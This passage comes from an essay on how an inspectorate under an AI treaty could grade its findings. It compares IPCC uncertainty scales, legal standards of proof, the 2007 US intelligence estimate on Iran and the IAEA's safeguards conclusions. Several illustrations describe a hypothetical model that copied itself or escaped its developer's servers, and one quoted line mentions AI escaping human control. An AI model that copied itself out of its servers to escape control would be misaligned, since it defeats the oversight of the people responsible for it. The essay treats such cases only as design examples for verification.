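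The IPCC also mixes the two methods. For its 2021 report, it took estimates of human-caused warming from three studies, at least one Bayesian and one classical, and chose the smallest range in tenths of a degree that covered all three. For 2010–2019 the studies gave 0.89–1.17°C, 0.92–1.30°C and 0.94–1.22°C, and the panel called 0.8–1.3°C "likely". Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood expresses only how compatible the evidence is with a claim, according to the best available method. He thinks decision-makers should not put such scores into a decision formula "except with extreme care". The minimum probabilities given earlier for inspection, suspension and sanctions came from such a formula.

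A breach panel can avoid much of this trouble. The IPCC has to summarise studies by scientists who use different methods, and Dethier notes that replacing their results with its own beliefs would change its role. Five investigators looking at one event are free to say how probable they think the breach is, given everything they know. The treaty should define the percentage as that probability.

### What a court should do with "likely, low confidence"

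In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from the weight of evidence behind it. The well-tested coin and the bent coin described earlier have the same probability of heads, but there is far more evidence behind that probability for the well-tested coin. Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill have tried to build something like weight into the IPCC's scales. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* describes and criticises their model.

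In the model, experts sort the possible analyses of the evidence by plausibility. Low confidence uses only the most plausible analyses, and each higher level adds less plausible ones, so the range of probabilities widens or stays the same. A panel might report that the probability of a breach is 65–75% with medium confidence, or 40–85% with high confidence. Under a 60% threshold for suspension, the developer would lose access if the treaty required medium confidence, because the whole 65–75% range is above the threshold. It would keep access if the treaty required high confidence.

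This is attractive because governments could demand more confidence for harsher responses. But *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* objects that nobody has a principled way to rank the analyses. Published climate estimates often rest on one line of evidence each, so they don't represent what anybody believes given all the evidence. If every analysis did use all the evidence, they would all have the same weight of evidence behind them, so the ranking couldn't measure weight. Investigators on a small panel could avoid the problem of partial evidence by each considering the whole file, but they would still have to rank each other's analyses.

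Without an accepted formula, a court that receives "likely, low confidence" should first ask why confidence is low. The investigators may already have lowered the probability to reflect the problem, so the court shouldn't automatically lower it again. Dethier sensibly suggests that experts should lower the likelihood if they know an omitted problem would weaken the claim, and lower the confidence if they can't tell whether it would weaken or strengthen it. Suppose investigators follow this rule and report a 70% probability with low confidence because half the logs are missing and could help either side. Then 70% is still the best estimate, and a court that cut it to 60% would be assuming, without evidence, that the missing logs favour the developer.

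Low confidence is still a reason to hesitate. If more evidence can be obtained, the court should order an inspection and postpone the final finding, perhaps with a temporary suspension. If the evidence is permanently lost and the dispute is about compensation between two companies, someone has to bear the loss, and 70% meets the civil standard. With a threshold of 90% for sanctions, the court cannot impose them at 70%, whatever the confidence level.

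The rodeo case suggests one more safeguard, which doesn't require a numerical threshold. A treaty could forbid a finding of breach, however high the probability, unless some of the evidence concerns the specific act.

### Publishing a conversion table

A table that translated "beyond a reasonable doubt" as 95% and "clear and convincing" as 75% would give false precision. Judges who use these phrases every day don't agree on the figures, and lawyers from other legal traditions would have even less reason to accept American ones. A treaty can instead state its thresholds as percentages and leave the phrases out.

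Weinstein quoted a warning from the medieval philosopher Maimonides that also applies to percentages. Maimonides wrote that if judges may punish on near-certainty, some will settle for a little less, then less still, until they punish people on slight probabilities. A published threshold makes it easier to notice if the deciding body lowers its standard, but it can't stop investigators from raising their estimates to meet it.

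There should also be few thresholds. Two of the ten judges in Weinstein's district gave identical figures for the two intermediate standards, and McCauliff concluded that adding more standards would only create confusion. One threshold for suspension and another for sanctions, such as the invented 60% and 90%, are probably enough. With a gap that wide, a panel's ordinary errors of a few points will seldom change the outcome unless its estimate is close to a threshold.

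## The 2007 US estimate on Iran's nuclear weapons work

Judges have little experience with findings that carry a confidence level, but newspapers and foreign ministries gained some in December 2007, when the United States published a graded judgment on whether Iran was secretly developing nuclear weapons. It came from a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of written judgment that US intelligence agencies produce. Iran had promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make nuclear weapons, so the estimate dealt with a suspected violation of a strict prohibition. It is a rare case in which a graded finding about a secret programme became front-page news and later evidence allowed outsiders to check the grades. However, the estimate was an assessment for American officials, not a legal ruling, and it did not concern AI.

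### What the agencies judged

The table summarises the main judgments about weapons work in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007), the declassified summary:

| Judgment | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Until autumn 2003, Iranian military bodies were developing nuclear weapons under government direction | High |
| Iran halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003 | High |
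| The halt lasted at least several years | High |
| The halt covered the entire programme | Only moderate, for two participants |
| Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007 | Moderate |
| Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons | Moderate to high |
| Iran currently intended to develop nuclear weapons | "We do not know" |

The summary opened with the halt, but a footnote narrowed the claim considerably. The analysts defined "nuclear weapons program" as designing a weapon, turning the design into a usable device, and any covert conversion or enrichment of uranium. The definition excluded Iran's declared civil enrichment. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, if they run for longer, material for a bomb.

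Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, a CIA-commissioned study of the affair, points out that the supply of fissile material determined how soon Iran could have a bomb. Designing the device was well-understood engineering. Iran had therefore halted the easier part of the work, weapon design, while openly continuing to enrich uranium, which was harder.

The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, and the National Intelligence Council, which had coordinated the estimate, were less confident than the other participants. They agreed that Iran had stopped the activities that the agencies knew about, but because of gaps in the intelligence, they were less sure that those activities made up the whole programme. Investigators of a self-copying model could face the same problem if they were certain that a developer had shut down the servers they found, but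 much less certain that there were no others.

In May 2005 the agencies expressed high confidence that Iran "currently is determined to develop nuclear weapons". Thomas Fingar, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, still told Congress in July 2007 that Iran was "determined", according to the Washington Examiner's *NIE*. Four months later the agencies no longer knew what Iran intended.

But the US intelligence agencies' timetable had hardly changed. In 2005 they thought Iran was unlikely to make a weapon before the early to middle 2010s. In 2007 they thought it would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015, so a government mainly concerned with how soon Iran could build a bomb had little reason to relax.

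The change came from new intelligence that arrived in the first half of 2007, when a draft repeating the 2005 view was nearly finished. In Fingar and Bruno's *Fingar*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Fingar accepted the term "about-face" and said that three teams had checked whether the new material was Iranian deception. The 2005 analysts may also have been too ready to assume the worst. The journalist Gareth Porter quotes Fingar as recalling that nonproliferation specialists tended to infer "malign intentions", while regional specialists had more varied views. An AI inspectorate could have a similar bias if it hired only people who worry about runaway models, or only people who build models.

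### A page of definitions

After being badly wrong about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction in 2002, the agencies added a page on vocabulary to every estimate. The 2007 page showed seven grades of likelihood along a line, from "remote" to "almost certainly", without percentages. "Might" and "may" could mean that analysts were unable to assess the likelihood. "We cannot rule out" meant that something was unlikely but important enough to mention.

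The 2007 intelligence directive did not define confidence levels, but the estimate did. High confidence generally meant that the information was of high quality or that the question allowed a solid judgment. Moderate confidence meant that the information was credible and plausible but not sufficiently corroborated. Low confidence meant that the information was questionable or too fragmentary, or that the analysts had serious concerns about their sources.

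The estimate departed from its own page of definitions by using "moderate-to-high" confidence, which the page doesn't define, and by stating most of its confidence levels without any likelihood. In *Looking at the Fine Print*, Wheaton objected to the judgment that Iranian military entities "were working" on weapons until 2003. He argued that the agencies had no reason to write "we assess" if they knew this for certain, and should have added a term such as "virtually certain" if they didn't. He tried several meanings of "confidence" and found none that fitted the text.

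Wheaton also cites a student's thesis on forty years of national estimates. Statements with likelihood terms proved right about 75% of the time, and statements worded as certainties about 50%. But the two groups of statements may have addressed questions of different difficulty.

The agencies made the opposite mistake when they assessed "with low confidence that Iran probably has imported" some weapons-usable material. This is a real example of a "likely, with low confidence" judgment. In *Estimative Language, Then and Now*, Lewis (2008) thought the wording mostly gave hostile officials a "permission slip" to disregard the estimate.

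The missing likelihoods matter most for the judgment that Iran had not restarted its programme. Suppose analysts privately put the probability of the 2003 halt at 95%. "Moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted could accompany a 90% probability that the halt still held, or a 60% probability. The chance that the programme was inactive in mid-2007 would then be either

0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%, or 0.95 × 0.6 = 57%.

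The chance of an active programme would therefore be 14.5% in one case and 43% in the other. Under the invented weights used earlier, an inspection requires a chance of at least 20%, so only the second case would justify one. The summary gives a likelihood term for part of this question only several paragraphs later, where the analysts judged that covert conversion and enrichment "probably had not been restarted".

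*Analytic Confidence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) distinguishes three things analysts can mean by confidence: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. The definitions page mainly covers the reliability of the evidence. A reader in 2005 might have taken "high confidence" as a promise that the judgment on Iran's determination would last, but that is not part of the definition.

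### Six days from approval to publication

The heads of the intelligence agencies met on 27 November 2007 to approve the estimate and first decided not to publish any of it. Treverton recounts that they put the halt in the opening sentence because it was the most important change from earlier assessments, and their new standards required them to highlight such changes. They were writing for senior officials who already knew the difference between designing a bomb and enriching uranium.

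President Bush overruled them on publication that weekend. In his memoir, which Treverton quotes, Bush said he disliked the idea but wanted to "shape the news stories with the facts". Vice President Cheney said, "Everything leaks." Fingar's memoir gives a better reason, that the United States had used its earlier judgments to win over other governments and owed them a correction. The summary came out on Monday 3 December.

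Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, told Treverton that the White House could not rewrite the three-page text before releasing it. He said Congress had the classified version, would compare it with the public one, and would accuse the administration of manipulating intelligence, as many people believed it had over Iraq. The text, which was written for specialists, therefore went to the press almost unchanged.

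The agencies were partly to blame for the surprise. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Congress had already directed them to prepare an unclassified summary of the key judgments. Treverton finds it hard to believe that nobody foresaw the effect of the opening clause, at least on Congress.

### From Los Angeles to Tehran

The Los Angeles Times headline *Iran's nuclear ambitions on hold, U.S. agencies conclude* differs considerably from what the agencies said. They said they did not know Iran's ambitions, and they were less confident that its nuclear weapons programme was still on hold in 2007 than that Iran had halted it in 2003.

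Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory". Bush, who had warned of "World War III" in October, called the judgment "eye-popping" and later wrote that the estimate had "a big impact", though "not a good one". He wondered whether analysts had underestimated Iran by trying so hard not to repeat their mistake on Iraq. Some of his supporters suspected the analysts of trying to block a tougher policy. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, told Treverton that he had spent several afternoons pressing two of the officials responsible to prove their case, and that they had done so.

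Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, accepted that Iran had apparently stopped its weapons work "for a certain period of time" in 2003 but thought it had since resumed, the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs (2007) reported two days after the estimate's release. The French foreign ministry said its position on Iran had not changed, according to Iran Watch's *U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran Concludes that Iran's Nuclear Weapon Effort was Halted in 2003*.

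When the summary appeared, an American diplomat was trying to win Chinese and European support for a third round of UN sanctions (Bruno, 2007, *A December Surprise on Iran Intelligence*). Bush thought momentum for sanctions then faded among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese, but the Security Council still adopted a third round in March 2008. Ironically, the agencies had concluded with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons work mainly because of international pressure.

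The estimate probably had more effect on the military option. Goodman and Bowen (2008), in *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"*, concluded that it had removed any grounds for military action for the foreseeable future. Fingar, in The American Interest's *It's Complicated* (2013), wrote that he was glad if the estimate had prevented a war, but that this had never been the authors' aim. Nobody can know whether Bush would have attacked without it.

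In February 2008 the director of national intelligence, Mike McConnell, told a Senate committee that he would change how the estimate described Iran's programme. He did not withdraw the judgment about the halt.

### Checking the grades

American officials stood by the estimate's main judgments for years. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told Congress in January 2012 that Iran was keeping its options open and that he did not know if it would eventually decide to build a weapon. About twelve years after the estimate, Fingar wrote in *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE* that later reviews had confirmed its key findings several times. Those reviews are only modest support because US agencies were checking their own work. Some foreign intelligence services believed that Iran had continued some weapons work after 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Iran Nuclear NIE of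 2007* (2010).

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provided an outside check in December 2015. China Daily's *No credible evidence on Iran's atomic bomb plan after 2009* (2015) reported that the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, had said beforehand that its assessment would not give a "yes or no" answer on whether Iran had pursued a weapons programme. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues Regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that Iran had carried out a range of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device as a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, and some activities afterwards.

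The activities had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills and capabilities, according to the passage reproduced in The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*. The IAEA had "no credible indications" of such work after 2009. Its board of governors adopted a resolution on the assessment later that month.

These conclusions fit the 2007 grades fairly well. The finding that a coordinated effort ended in 2003 supports the high-confidence judgment about the halt. Since some work took place later, the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council were right to be less confident that everything had stopped. The judgment that Iran had not restarted by mid-2007 is harder to score, because it depends on whether a few later studies count as a programme.

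Further evidence came from an Iranian archive that Israeli intelligence seized and Israel disclosed in 2018. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2021) reviewed selected documents and found that senior Iranian officials had decided in the late 1990s to manufacture nuclear weapons and test one underground, and that the programme had made more technical progress than outsiders had understood. The agencies were therefore right about the government's role before 2003. But evidence of Iran's progress up to that point can't establish how complete the halt was.

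The 2005 judgment is harder to defend. The agencies said with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, then abandoned that judgment within three years, although nobody had proved it wrong.

### How much grading was to blame

Most of the trouble in December 2007 would have happened without any confidence grades. If the agencies had deleted them all and opened with "Iran halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003", editors would have had the same story. Iran would have looked much worse if the agencies had kept the same grades but opened with the secret military programme that ran until 2003 and the enrichment that was still going on.

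Fingar told Bruno that if he had expected publication, he would have kept the judgments but framed them differently. He would have explained that a bomb needs fissile material, a means of delivery and a device, and that Iran had stopped working only on the device. Hadley also thought the agencies would have written the summary "very differently" for the public.

The footnote also caused trouble because the agencies' definition of a weapons programme left out Iran's declared uranium enrichment. The Security Council had demanded in 2006 that Iran stop this enrichment and imposed sanctions when it did not, so a reader who missed the footnote could easily think that Iran had complied. A body investigating an AI red line should avoid inventing its own definition of the offence. If it has to examine something narrower than the treaty prohibits, it should explain this in the opening sentence.

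Grading contributed to the confusion. Without likelihoods, nobody could tell how probable a restarted programme was. Replacing one high-confidence judgment with an opposing one also made the label look unreliable. At Hadley's press briefing, reporters asked why the government had been wrong for two years, though a reversed yes-or-no verdict would have prompted the same question.

Hadley later suggested a pie chart in which each slice would represent a question, sized by its importance to the United States, and show how much the agencies knew about it. The slice for enrichment would have been bigger than the slice for weapon design, so good news about the design could not have dominated. In the self-copying case, whether a copy is still running might deserve a bigger slice than whether the model escaped in June. However, someone would have to decide on the sizes, and the accused developer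 would probably want a say.

### What each side can claim

Supporters of graded findings can point out that the disagreements arose over judgments marked as less certain. Barak disagreed with the American agencies about whether Iran had resumed work, a judgment in which they had only moderate confidence. The IAEA's later evidence cast most doubt on whether the halt was complete, a judgment to which two participants had given a lower grade. A flat statement that Iran had stopped would have hidden both weaknesses. But the estimate's opening clause affected how people read it far more than the grades did.

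Those who prefer a verdict can fairly object that the agencies never ruled on whether Iran had broken its promise, despite their high confidence that its military had worked on nuclear weapons under government direction. The public argument was almost entirely about the halt, whereas a body required to give a verdict would have had to address the earlier conduct. The State Department came close to doing so in a July 2010 report on treaty compliance, which stated without any confidence level that Iran had had a comprehensive weapons programme and had halted it in 2003. On Iran's conduct in 2007, however, a cautious tribunal with the same evidence of weapons work would have had to report "no breach established", which Ahmadinejad could have celebrated as he did the estimate.

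The case gives mixed support to separating the grading from the decision. Fingar insisted that analysts should inform policy and let others choose it, and Hayden's account suggests that the analysts held to their judgment under pressure. But no government had agreed beforehand how to respond to a halt that might be incomplete, so each fitted the finding to the policy it already had. The White House also had less than a week to prepare. An AI treaty could give the deciding body a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, between receiving a finding and publishing it. The accused developer's government could use that time to press for changes to the opening sentence, unless the treaty allowed no edits after delivery.

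## How nuclear safeguards conclusions are graded

The IAEA also judges Iran's nuclear activities. When its evidence is weaker, it makes a narrower claim instead of using likelihood terms or confidence levels, as US analysts did in 2007. The campaign for AI red lines wants a technical body modelled on the IAEA, so the agency's method is relevant here, although the agency developed it for uranium and plutonium and the disputes about it concern governments' nuclear programmes.

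### Broad and narrow conclusions

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which obliges them to declare all their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. Many have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. In 2025 inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 checks at more than 1,400 sites, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a news article on the IAEA's latest annual Safeguards Statement. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states that year, with these results:

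| Conclusion for 2025 | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol | 75 |
| Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 |
| Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | Comprehensive agreement only | 32 |
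| The specific items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 |
| Material under safeguards in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows | The five nuclear powers in the treaty | 5 |
| None | Comprehensive agreement with an outdated protocol for small quantities | 11 |

These add up to 189. The remaining state seems to be Iran, because the agency could not draw a conclusion about material at several Iranian facilities (*EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026).

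The first row is the agency's "broader conclusion", the only one that covers secret as well as declared material. According to a table by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), inspectors first make a finding, for example that they saw no indication of diversion (moving material out of peaceful use) or of undeclared material or activities. The agency then turns this into the positive statement that all material remained in peaceful activities. For a state in the second row, the agency has found no indication of diversion but is still evaluating whether the state is hiding anything.

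A country can be placed in a lower tier without being accused of anything. The agency could not give Ukraine the broader conclusion for 2025 because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some of its declared material. It still drew a conclusion for the country and found nothing that suggested a proliferation concern.

The states in the last row have little or no nuclear material, and their outdated protocols suspend the duty to give the IAEA an initial report on all of it. The IAEA says this significantly affects its ability to draw a credible conclusion. JAEA's table shows that the IAEA drew conclusions for all such states in 2023 but stopped doing so for 15 of them in 2024. Four of the 15 amended their protocols in 2025. None of these changes in grade was a response to misconduct.

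A similar system for AI would let inspectors say that a developer's declared models stayed on its servers, without claiming that it had no undeclared ones. That is more informative than "no breach established" and includes no probability that readers could misunderstand. But journalists would be tempted to read the tiers as a ranking of suspects.

### What inspectors try to detect

The numbers behind these conclusions describe the inspections. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat the agency's technical objectives as a separate component of the system from its findings and conclusions. Three quantities define those objectives. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive. A timeliness goal is how quickly inspectors should be able to detect that this amount is missing. Detection probability is the chance that they will detect a diversion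 if one has occurred.

The IAEA (2022) sets out the standard figures in its *Safeguards Glossary*:

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

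The timeliness goals reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes a definition of this "conversion time" that excludes the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device.

Suppose a state stores highly enriched uranium in 100 identical containers, each holding 2.5 kg of uranium-235. To divert one significant quantity it has to empty ten of them. If inspectors open 20 containers at random, the probability that all 20 are full is

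(90/100) × (89/99) × … × (71/81) ≈ 0.095.

The detection probability is therefore about 90%. To meet the timeliness goal, the inspectors would have to repeat the check every month or rely on seals and cameras between checks. If they opened only three containers, they would have a 27% chance of catching the diversion. The state could instead take 250 grams from every container, and inspectors would then need precise measurements to notice.

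The probability that a state is honest after a clean inspection depends on how probable cheating was beforehand, as with the test for unauthorised copying, so a clean result does not mean a 90% chance of honesty. If analysts first thought there was a 1% chance that the state had emptied ten containers, a clean inspection would reduce it to about 0.1%, but if they started at 50%, it would fall only to about 9%. The agency does not publish a starting probability for any country, and its member states would be unlikely to accept one. The calculation also does not cover uranium in a secret building, since inspectors can sample only the containers they know about.

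The conclusions can also affect the objectives. The glossary allows longer detection times in states where the agency has concluded there are no undeclared materials or activities. A state in the top tier may therefore receive fewer checks than one below it. This makes sense for a small inspectorate, but an early mistake could go unnoticed for longer.

The IAEA estimates that before the attacks of June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. That contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, so newspapers report that it would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The figure measures how much damage a diversion could do, not whether Iran has diverted anything. By November 2026 the agency had been unable to verify this material for about 17 months, against a timeliness goal of one month.

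### "Not in a position to provide assurance"

When the IAEA can't give a normal conclusion, it uses standard phrases. According to the IAEA, its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board of Governors in 2025 that until Iran helped resolve the outstanding questions, the agency would "not be in a position to provide assurance" that the country's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in November 2026 the agency said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material.

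The double negative is deliberate, and readers can easily lose track of it. The statement would be true whether Iran had moved its uranium to a secret bomb workshop or the uranium lay untouched under the rubble of a tunnel. The Iranian outlet Tabnak correctly noted in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) that the November report did not by itself prove diversion.

Under these formulas, missing evidence counts against the state, just as it counts against a developer who seeks a certificate before release. An AI treaty could apply the same rule in regular inspections and still presume innocence in a breach inquiry, as long as nobody treated "no assurance" as a finding of guilt.

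The agency writes more directly about past events. The IAEA (2025) "assesses" that people at Lavisan-Shian, an undeclared site in Tehran, drilled a disc of natural uranium metal to make flakes and then processed them chemically at least twice. The sentence has no "likely" and no confidence level, so readers can't tell how confident the agency is.

Its expressions of alarm are vaguer still. A report for the June 2026 Board meeting called the lack of access "a matter of proliferation concern", and in September Grossi called it "a matter of serious proliferation concern". The agency publishes no scale that defines how much "serious" adds, so delegates who notice the word have to guess how much worse the evidence has become.

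### The Board's yes or no

Under Article XII.C of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board, a body of 35 governments. The Board "shall" call on the state to remedy any non-compliance that it finds, and "shall" report it to all members of the agency, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The article doesn't define non-compliance or give a deadline for the report.

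Under Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, the Board may also send the same reports if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board must therefore report if it finds non-compliance, and may report if it finds only that the evidence is inadequate. This is a useful model for an AI treaty because it allows missing evidence to be reported without treating it as proof of a breach.

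The Board's main decisions on undeclared nuclear work since 2004 are easier to compare side by side:

| Date | State | Decision | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | Libya | Found non-compliance and reported it "for information purposes only" | No vote |
| November 2004 | South Korea | Expressed "serious concern" | No vote |
| March 2005 | Egypt | Made no finding | No vote |
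| September 2005 | Iran | Found non-compliance, postponed the report | 22–1–12 |
| February 2006 | Iran | Reported to the Security Council | 27–3–5 |
| June 2025 | Iran | Found non-compliance, postponed the report | 19–3–11 |
| November 2025 | Iran | Demanded information and access | 19–3–12 |
| June 2026 | Iran | Repeated the finding, did not report | 21–3–10 |
| September 2026 | Iran | Reported to the Security Council | 23–3–8 |

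In August 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers four years earlier without telling the agency. They had made only about 0.2 grams, but some of it was 77% uranium-235, not far below weapons grade. They had also separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s. Egypt had failed to declare uranium and some experiments that irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the director general, called South Korea's failures a matter of "serious concern" and Egypt's a matter of "concern". Both governments cooperated, and the Board didn't vote on whether either had been non-compliant.

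Iran had hidden much more. In November 2003 ElBaradei reported that it had concealed work on enrichment and plutonium separation for many years, although the quantities of material were small there too. The Board "strongly deplored" these breaches but did not find Iran in non-compliance. Almost two years later it decided that the same breaches, described in the same report, constituted non-compliance. The evidence had not changed much, but Iran had resumed converting uranium, a step that comes before enrichment, after suspending this work during negotiations with Britain, France and Germany.

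### Carlson and Goldschmidt on what counts

Two former safeguards officials have drawn different lessons from these cases. John Carlson, who ran Australia's safeguards office, argued in *Defining Noncompliance* (2009) that the Board has to use judgment, because breaches of a safeguards agreement can range from a late form to a hidden enrichment plant. The Board also does not need proof that a state diverted material before it finds non-compliance. On this approach, it could reasonably treat South Korea more gently than Iran, because South Korea's experiments were tiny and had ended, and its government disclosed them itself.

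Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department from 1999 to 2005, was more critical in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009). He thought the agency's lenient treatment of South Korea and Egypt set bad precedents, which other states could cite when their own breaches were discovered. He wanted the agency's staff to report breaches consistently and leave political considerations to others.

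Goldschmidt has the better argument on consistency. The Libyan case shows that a non-compliance finding need not be harsh. Libya had run a secret weapons programme and then renounced it, and the Board found it non-compliant but praised its cooperation and did not ask the Security Council to act. The Board could have done the same for South Korea eight months later. But Carlson is right that somebody has to separate trivial breaches from grave ones. An AI treaty could do this in its text, for example by creating a lesser offence of failing to report an experiment. Governments would then not have to decide how serious a breach is after learning whose developer committed it.

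### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board decided that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly amounted to non-compliance "in the context of Article XII.C". The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) repeats that wording. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the decision. On 31 May the IAEA (2025) had reported that Iran still offered no technically credible explanation for undeclared nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency linked all three to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s.

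This charge was practical because the governments only had to agree on whether Iran had answered the inspectors' questions, not on whether it had wanted a bomb two decades earlier. The developer with missing logs could face a similar charge. If a treaty required developers to keep their logs and explain any gaps, investigators could establish a breach of that duty beyond serious doubt, even if they never learned whether the model had copied itself.

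Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in soon afterwards. Iran then barred inspectors from the damaged sites. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran also cancelled an arrangement for resuming inspections after the Board's resolution of November 2025. JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* (2026) reports that Western officials discussed a referral to the Security Council in June 2026 but left it out of a new resolution.

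The Board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after its finding and for the first time in 20 years. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes the arguments. Iran's ambassador said that the American and Israeli strikes had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible". Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the report had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. Western governments replied that safeguards obligations were not optional.

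The report has achieved little so far. Russia and China can veto any new measure, and within about a week they had vetoed the mandate of a UN panel of experts on Iran, according to a British statement listed by Newsroom America. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor in September but no other facility. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that Tehran was "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

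### Time for diplomacy, or a way to avoid deciding

Supporters of the agency's cautious language can argue that it lets inspectors raise the alarm while governments keep talking. Iran's case gives this view some support. Iran suspended much of its enrichment work during the talks from 2003 to 2005, and the threat of a formal finding remained when it restarted conversion. South Korea's case also ended well, as it cooperated and the agency gave it the broader conclusion for the first time in 2008.

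The second Iranian delay is harder to defend. In a joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four Western governments listed each postponement and concluded that patience had brought no improvement. They told the Board that Grossi and his staff "have done their job – it's time that the Board do the same". They were partly criticising themselves, because they had sponsored the resolutions that delayed the report. The case is also a poor test of whether patience works, because the bombing began one day after the finding and gave Iran a new reason to keep inspectors out.

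The other reading is that vague wording lets the Board avoid a decision. This fits South Korea and Egypt best, where "serious concern" and "concern" let governments respond without saying yes or no. It fits Iran less well, because the 2003 report stated plainly that Iran had breached its obligations and the Board still waited almost two years. In June 2025 the Board itself clearly found Iran in breach, then spent 15 months deciding when to tell the Security Council. A yes-or-no verdict didn't prevent either delay, so graded language can't be the main cause.

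The requirement for a second vote did more to slow the response. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* explains that the finding did not by itself send the case to the Security Council. An AI treaty could remove the second vote by having the secretariat forward any finding of breach within, say, 30 days. Goldschmidt has proposed a further step, a standing Security Council resolution that would automatically give inspectors wider powers in any state the Board found non-compliant. Automatic consequences would make it harder to protect a friendly government or a favoured company after the finding, but they would also give governments a stronger reason to abstain on the finding itself. Eleven abstained in June 2025, when the consequences were still optional.

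## How international AI assessments state uncertainty

The two main international assessments of AI address broad questions, such as what AI systems can do and how well anyone can control them, whereas the IAEA draws conclusions about particular states. The assessments are AI's closest equivalent to the IPCC's reports, so a new inspectorate might want to borrow their vocabulary, but neither opens with a table that ties words like "likely" to probabilities or defines levels of confidence.

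The older assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*, grew out of the 2023 summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park in England. Its interim edition came out in May 2024 and its first full edition in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. The other assessment comes from a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly created in 2025.

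### Undefined words in the 2026 report

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* uses likelihood terms and descriptions of evidence, but its summary and introduction don't define them. Five of its statements show how much a reader has to guess:

| Wording | Subject | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "AI systems are very likely to have contributed to the trend observed" | Growth in phishing and deepfakes | How probable this is, and how large the contribution was |
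| "General-purpose AI will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks" | Jobs | How many tasks, and by when |
| "it is plausible that progress could slow or plateau" | AI capabilities up to 2030 | Whether this is more probable than steady or faster progress, which are also "plausible" |
| "Some experts consider such scenarios implausible" | AI escaping human control | How many experts hold this view, and what probability the others give |
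| "There is now strong evidence" | Use of AI by criminal and state-sponsored hackers | What makes evidence strong, and how common the practice is |

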